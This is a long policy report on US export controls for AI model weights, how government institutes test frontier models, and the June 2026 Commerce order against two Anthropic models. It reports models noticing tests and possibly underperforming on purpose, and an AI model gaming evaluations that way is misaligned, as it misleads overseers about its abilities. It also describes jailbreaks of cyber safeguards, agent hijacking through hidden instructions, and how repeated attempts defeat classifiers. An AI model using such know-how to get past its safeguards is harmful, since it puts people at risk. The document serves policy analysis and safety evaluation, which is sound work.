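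Someone also had to decide which open-weight model was the best. An exporter could ask BIS for a ruling or classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The government's testers would thus have had a modest part in export control, because their judgment of open-weight models could decide whether a closed model needed a license.

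### Why BIS counted operations

BIS called the amount of computation used to train a model a "reasonable proxy" for its performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of data and computation. It also said there was general agreement that, for a fixed architecture, more computation goes with better performance.

BIS also noted that developers set a "compute budget" before they start training. It did not explain why this helps with licensing, but a company that knows its budget can tell months in advance whether it will need a license. A test score is available only once there is a model to test. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought that more capable models were likely to have some that nobody had yet seen in existing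 models.

The weak point in BIS's argument is the condition that the architecture stays fixed, because developers keep improving their architectures and training methods. BIS knew this, since it partly attributed closed models' lead to proprietary advances that got more capability out of the same computing power. Two models trained with the same number of operations could therefore differ considerably in capability. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

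BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because models below it were already on servers around the world and had foreign competitors, so controlling them would have achieved little. It described models trained with 10^26 operations as the next generation, and said government experts agreed that these would make it significantly easier to threaten US security. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. The entry seems to have been meant mainly for models that companies had not yet built.

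### How the control ended

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025. Accounts of the rule often date the rescission itself to that month.

According to GAO, the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and that BIS planned to publish a formal notice and then a replacement.

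The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with the countries it put in a second tier. These complaints are about the framework as a whole, and mostly about chips, and none is an argument that model weights are safe to export.

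The formal notice was slow to arrive, and in mid-2026 Miller & Chevalier (2026) pointed out that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule still required a company to get a license to export weights covered by 4E091, and the company's protection was a public promise not to enforce that requirement. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked Congress's auditors to determine whether the press release was itself a "rule", which matters because agencies must submit their rules to Congress.

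Commerce drafted a replacement, sent it for review in late February 2026, and withdrew it in March. The terms reported in Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* covered chips, with stricter conditions for larger purchases.

4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce decided to restrict two Anthropic models, but Commerce used an is-informed letter instead. The entry would have been of little use for that purpose because the rule that created it did not restrict API access.

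The remote access rule removed the entry on November 19, 2026. The Vanguard USA quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced". That is a good reason to tidy up the regulations, but it has no bearing on whether weights should be controlled.

In January 2025, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the Diffusion Rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. The prediction has held up well for chips, since the administration dropped one set of global controls and later wrote another, but the administration did not write a new entry for weights. The weights of a closed American model are still subject to the EAR, but with 4E091 gone, BIS has to use other means to restrict them, such as a letter to the developer or a rule about who receives them.

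## What do government evaluators test?

CAISI and UK AISI mainly want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons.

### From the agreement to the feedback

CAISI can't require developers to hand over their models, so American evaluations start with a voluntary agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. Tom's Hardware described these five companies as all the major American developers, though they don't include Meta.

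The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so they can see what someone could do with stolen weights or a good jailbreak. Since June 2026 the White House has asked companies for access up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That is enough time to run thousands of automated questions but leaves little time for slow experiments with human volunteers.

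CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies, through which evaluators from across the government can take part in tests and give feedback. Some of the work happens in classified settings because testers may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, and because the test questions themselves could help an enemy. Under Executive Order 14409, security agencies have also developed a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

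After testing, the evaluators share their findings with the developer. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so the company can fix a weakness, release the model anyway or hold it back. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

Outsiders seldom learn what the testers told the company, but some findings appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It suggests that the British institute has been better at testing. That may be right, but the cards are weak evidence for it, since the companies might have left out CAISI findings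 that were classified.

### Ability, uplift and safeguards

A model's ability is what it can do without restrictions. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than without it. Safeguard strength is how hard it is to get the released version to give help it is meant to refuse.

| Measurement | Version of the model | Typical test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Reduced or no safeguards | The model attempts hacking tasks or expert-level questions. | Share of tasks solved |
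| Uplift | Often reduced safeguards | Volunteers attempt a task, some with the model and some without it. | Difference in success rates |
| Safeguard strength | The version on sale | Testers make forbidden requests, both plainly and with jailbreaks. | Share of requests refused, or hours needed to find a jailbreak |

Different tests can give different results for the same model. A model might pass an expert chemistry exam but give a novice almost no uplift, because a search engine offers the same facts or because the hands-on work is the hard part. Another might give a large uplift in its laboratory version but very little in its public version, because the safeguards work.

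For export control, the relevant measurement depends on whether the foreign customer gets the model's weights or only API access. Someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so ability and uplift matter most. A customer with only API access has to get past the safeguards first, and the company can watch for attempts and close the account.

CAISI tested ability and safeguards separately in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. To test the safeguards, CAISI checked whether the model would help develop software exploits and how many sensitive biological questions it blocked compared with American models. CAISI also tried jailbreaks and "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email.

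### Cyber tests with American models

UK AISI used two kinds of test on several American models to study how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarizes the study.

The first is a set of 70 separate tasks in four levels of difficulty, from work that needs no technical training to problems for experts. They cover finding vulnerabilities, taking apart finished programs to see how they work, attacking websites, and cryptography. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, performed about as well on them as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was level with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

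The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model has to complete 32 steps on its own, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did best, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to finishing.

A long attack can be hard to complete even when each step is easy. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step and could not retry, it would get through all 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it would succeed about 72% of the time. Real models can retry, but the arithmetic shows how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This effect also helps explain why UK AISI can't tell whether a model that fails lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

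UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from the 70 tasks because they come from fewer scenarios. The network test also probably overstates what a model could do to a well-defended target, because the simulated company has no security staff trying to stop the attack. But UK AISI may have slightly underrated the open-weight models, which it did not tune for the tests.

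*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a narrower test, ExploitBench, to compare a Chinese model with others. Testers give the model a known vulnerability and measure how often it can write a complete, working attack. A model could do well on this test and still be poor at finding vulnerabilities by itself.

### DualChem, a test of ambiguous chemistry questions

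In fall 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop. Experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, on topics such as designing molecules and synthesizing substances, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize. DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For example, a user might ask how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one, without indicating which they want.

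Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Their judgments of a question's danger often differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

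The second finding seems more useful to a regulator than the accuracy figures. If models answer questions that they themselves flag as risky, developers have a safeguard problem they could fix. An accuracy of 67% is hard to interpret, because a chemist could spot many of the wrong answers and use the rest, but a beginner might not know which answers are wrong.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But Scale's reported figures cover the models' own answers and judgments, and don't show how much better a novice would do with those answers.

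Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Max Fenkell, who heads its policy work, argues that governments need their own tests for this reason. The secrecy also means that independent chemists can't check whether the questions are any good.

### How to measure uplift

The direct way to measure uplift is a trial with people. Suppose 80 volunteers with no laboratory training try to write a workable procedure for growing a harmless virus. Forty of them have only a search engine, and 10 succeed (25%). The other 40 also have the model, and 18 succeed (45%). The uplift is 20 percentage points.

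With groups that small, chance could account for most of the difference. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 points either way, so the true uplift could be close to zero or as high as 40 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many volunteers. That is expensive, and it is difficult to arrange in the month before a release.

The result also depends on how the trial is designed. Biology students will gain less from basic explanations than people with no lab experience. A model may look very helpful in a two-hour trial but much less so in a two-week one, which gives the comparison group time to read. If the comparison group is allowed to use last year's chatbot, the trial measures only how much more the new model helps than the old one.

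CAISI had already acknowledged that automated tests are a poor substitute for such trials. In its early 2026 draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, it wrote that these tests work best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well for evaluations that involve people, as Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. On November 24, 2026, the office published a separate initial draft on uplift, CAISSI's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), numbered NIST SP 2400-801. The public can comment on it until February 22, 2027.

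A shared method would be valuable because two uplift figures are comparable only if the volunteers, task, time limit and comparison group are similar. Without a shared method, a developer could choose a trial design that makes its model look harmless, and an official who wanted to restrict the model could choose one that makes it look dangerous.

### How a test can mislead

A test can greatly understate what a model can do if the testers give it too little time, the wrong software tools, poor instructions or too few attempts. For example, a model that succeeds at a hacking task 5% of the time will probably fail if the testers try once. But an attacker who can keep trying without getting caught might make 50 independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

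High scores are therefore more informative than low ones. A working exploit written during testing shows that the model can write one, but if the model fails, a more patient team might still succeed with it later.

Test results also contain statistical error, which press coverage of benchmarks often leaves out. NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, as Jamison (2026) explained in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. The second is usually what a government wants to know, and it is less certain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. If the questions are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about

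1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 67% on 600 questions has a margin of about 4 points. One that solves half of 70 tasks has a margin of about 12, so a rival with a score 5 points higher may be no better.

NIST's publication recommends a more refined approach for some purposes, a family of statistical models that can estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. In a simple version, the probability p of a correct answer follows from

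log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about an 88% chance if its ability is 2 units higher. If the statistical model fits the data, the method can distinguish a strong AI model from one that scored well only because its test was easy.

The AI model may also notice that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that this "evaluation awareness" had risen in Chinese models from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, remarked in its reasoning that a scenario was likely fictional. A model may notice a test without changing its behavior, but testers can no longer assume that a model would act the same way with a real user. If a model is more careful during tests,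 its safeguards will look stronger than they are, and if it deliberately underperforms, evaluators will underestimate its abilities.

Testers in other countries face the same difficulties. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes, whose ten members include the United States and Britain, completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members still had open questions about how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

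A developer can decline to take part, offer only the public version of a model, or provide access too late for a thorough test, so the government might not see the models that most need testing.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed the executive order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The best account is Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that CAISI was still testing models internally and that the White House had made CAISI take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

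Later accounts differ on how far the halt went. Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped CAISI's model assessment reports. In November the Associated Press reported that the office had "stopped publishing its research", in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

NIST's website shows the broader version is wrong and even the narrower one needs an exception. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, a month after the reported order, and published the findings. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on July 23. CAISI has also continued to publish guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document recommends ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents,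 including how to monitor an agent, shut it down if it oversteps its instructions, and check its containment before restarting it. The uplift draft came out the next month.

Both July assessments covered Chinese models. The halt therefore seems to apply to reports on American ones, although the administration has not published the instruction and may have made exceptions case by case. In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped.

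The White House's testing framework, which it finalized by early August, is confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part, according to CBS News. The public relies on voluntary disclosures, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the White House's cyber office later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

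## What happened when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Friday night it had withdrawn both from all users, because the Commerce Department had told it to get a license before letting any foreign person use them. Commerce dropped the requirement on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

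The two models have the same weights but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a program in which companies and agencies use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

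Anthropic had reason to be careful. In one test, it gave each model a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88%), compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, then the newest Opus model. The test left out some of the browser's normal defenses, so a real attack would be harder. UK AISI, which tested early versions, concluded that Mythos 5 could attack a small company network with weak security once it was inside. On a new simulated network with some basic defenses, Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, but no model finished.

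Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8. If this all works, someone who asks Fable 5 for help with hacking gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give, and the case for a public release depended on that. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

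### The jailbreak UK AISI reported on release day

Anthropic also gave UK AISI the final version of Fable 5's safeguards to attack, and printed the institute's statement in the system card. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack.

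UK AISI called these interim results from a compressed test. It had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task, and it warned against using the time it took to compare the safeguards' strength with that of others. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (staff who attack models to find weaknesses), posted the same day that it had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior instead of one narrow task.

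Anthropic had predicted that the safeguards would hold for several days against top experts. They did not hold that long for single questions, but they had so far held for complete attacks, though the team attempting those had been trying for only two or three days.

### From Amazon's report to the letter

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, made the report that alarmed Washington. Its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal, cited by SiliconANGLE, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Anthropic later attributed the order to Amazon's report, though early coverage had guessed that the British jailbreak prompted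 it.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also dispute whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat.

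These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei rejected requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic may well have been willing to repair the model but not to take it offline in the meantime. Nobody could have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so officials who wanted the model gone that afternoon may have seen an offer to repair it as a refusal.

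Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei an is-informed letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. "Until further notice", he wrote, Anthropic had to apply for an individual license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the requirement, which covered every destination in the world and every "foreign person" wherever located. That term excludes US citizens and permanent residents, so Anthropic needed a license to let a German engineer on a work visa use either model, but not a German engineer with a green card. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

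He cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

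The second provision covers a short list of countries, but the order applied much more widely, including to Canadians and Koreans. Lutnick warned that Chinese, Russian or other military intelligence services might use the models, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence and did not explain why this danger required a worldwide ban. Export lawyers immediately questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export.

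### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic suspended the two models for everyone, although the order did not bar Americans from using them, because it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed online. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak.

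More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions in an open letter on June 14. Allied governments were also unhappy. British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The European Union lost an offer of access to Mythos that it had obtained only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

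UK AISI almost certainly lost access too, at least for a time, though there seems to be no public confirmation. The order contained no known exception for allied governments, and Anthropic had shut off access for all users. Chatham House says such curbs restrict foreign safety institutes, among others. If AISI did lose access, the order interrupted a team that was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards on release day and whose findings could have helped settle how weak those safeguards were.

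Fable 5, the public version, became available to everyone again in July, but early access to unreleased models is a separate matter. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it on September 1, although comparable American organizations got it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this a first for a major model. British officials suspect that American companies are aligning themselves with the administration. Anthropic has not explained the decision, and no public evidence connects it to the June order. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing Mythos 5, which is evidence against a general withdrawal.

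### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's report isn't public, so outsiders mostly rely on the two sides' accounts of it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

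Anthropic disagreed almost entirely. On June 12 it said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same problems. Many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

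This is good evidence on a narrow point. If Kimi K2.7 can do everything in Amazon's report, taking Fable 5 away from foreigners did not keep those particular abilities from Chinese intelligence. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. It does not show whether the same method would have worked on harder targets, where Mythos 5 is far better than its rivals. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities, though it had a large commercial interest in saying so. Dozens of security practitioners also said the reported jailbreaks showed no unique hacking ability, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

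Anthropic also argued that the safeguards had failed where a failure would do little harm. As a safety margin, it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets help only with routine work that falls within the margin. A more serious one gets help with something harmful, and a universal one bypasses the safeguards everywhere. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor and proposed that the industry adopt a common scale for jailbreak severity.

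Officials could have made a better case for intervening without relying on Amazon's examples. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if Fable 5's safeguards are easy to break, the public model carries the dangers of the restricted one. On that reasoning, the most worrying public evidence was the unfinished British jailbreak, which had already produced several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic had published this evidence on June 9, three days before the order, and there is no sign that American officials acted on it.

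### What part did the government's testers play?

Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's release, US officials, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested the model and approved its deployment.

According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. On Monday, June 15, three days after the order, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions, including the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, but not Fall. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

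Kessler gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee a different impression in July, saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which he said an is-informed letter does not need.

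Kessler's answer would be more convincing if Commerce had published the evaluation. The little that is known of CAISI's opinion counts against it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this judgment, and Anthropic had good reason to quote it. Strong safeguards can also still have a flaw. But if Anthropic reported the result accurately, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness was supposed to justify the order.

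### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's staff and federal officials were in contact almost every day after June 12. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). It removed the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

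Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, although the complaint had been about Fable 5. This order is understandable because Mythos 5 is protected mainly by restricting access to a short list of people, while Fable 5 is open to anyone and relies on the safeguards that Amazon had got around.

Anthropic's fix was to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. At a block rate of exactly 99%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^50). The figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block UK AISI's technique. The new classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

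The new classifier probably did little to hinder would-be attackers. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit, according to Anthropic's own tests.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement altogether in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that a license is "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

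| Date (2026) | License requirement | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | None | Project Glasswing partners | The public |
| June 12 | For any foreign person, anywhere | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Lifted for Mythos 5 for listed partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's | More than 100 US companies and agencies | No customers |
| June 30 | None | The same US organizations, with talks on adding others | No customers until July 1, then the public worldwide |

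### What Anthropic promised

The June 30 letter came with conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

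Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly tell the government and share the new safeguards for testing. Officials will also see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
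- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a large amount of computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and its competitors toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been working with government testers for almost two years. The promise to hand over the safeguards before release bears directly on the June dispute, which was about the safeguards rather than what the underlying model could do. Anthropic still describes the arrangement as voluntary, but Commerce restricted two of its models on a Friday afternoon in June, and Lutnick expressly kept the option of doing so again.

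### OpenAI's staged release, and a lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic had reason to suspect that the order was about more than a jailbreak. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

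Two weeks later, however, the government asked OpenAI to limit a release too. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration later approved the wider release.

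This weakens the theory that officials were simply punishing Anthropic, though they sent OpenAI a request before its launch and gave Anthropic a legal order after its own. OpenAI may have complied partly because of that order. In July Kessler reminded Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the president's voluntary testing program.

A lawsuit might have settled whether BIS has those tools, but it ended before any judge ruled. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case within days of the June 30 letter, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7.

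## Is using a model over the internet an export?

Using a model over the internet probably isn't an export under the current regulations, at least when a customer only sends questions and reads the answers. Lawyers who analyzed the June order mostly called its legal basis new or doubtful, but no court has ruled on it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the supposed export was the weights, the act of producing an answer, or the capability itself.

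### What the regulations mean by "export" and "release"

Two kinds of export could matter for an AI model. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) describes the first as sending it out of the United States "in any manner". The second is a deemed export, which requires a release and does not apply to object code.

A release happens only if the foreign person learns something. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), an inspection counts only if it "reveals" the technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained when it adopted this definition that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. So a foreign technician who has the password to a folder of chip designs but has never opened the folder has not received the designs.

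### Is a model an item, and of what kind?

In export law an item is a physical good, software or technology. Model weights don't fit any of the three well. They are odd as software because they are numbers rather than instructions, although the program that runs the model is useless without them. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use something else, while the EAR use "required" instead, as the law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in an analysis on Mondaq (2026). Weights are arguably technology because a person needs them to use the program. BIS apparently took a similar view in 2025, when it gave weights an E (technology) entry on the control list.

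The classification of weights matters most for foreigners who work in the United States. Letting a foreign engineer examine weights is a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are closer to object code. BIS evidently did not regard them as object code in 2025, because it wrote an exemption for some foreign employees into the AI Diffusion Rule that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

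Lutnick's June 12 letter restricted "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". According to Mondaq, if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word there does not refer to AI models.

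Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Between June 26 and June 30, foreign employees of the listed companies could use Mythos 5 without a license, but not Fable 5. This is hard to explain if the weights were the controlled item. In practice Commerce seems to have been licensing a service, although BIS had been telling companies since 2009 that such services were mostly outside its rules.

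### What BIS told cloud companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014

The first advisory opinion, BIS (2009), concerned companies that rent out computing capacity over the internet. BIS concluded that the service "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask customers about their nationality, and it was not the exporter of data that customers produced on its machines and took abroad.

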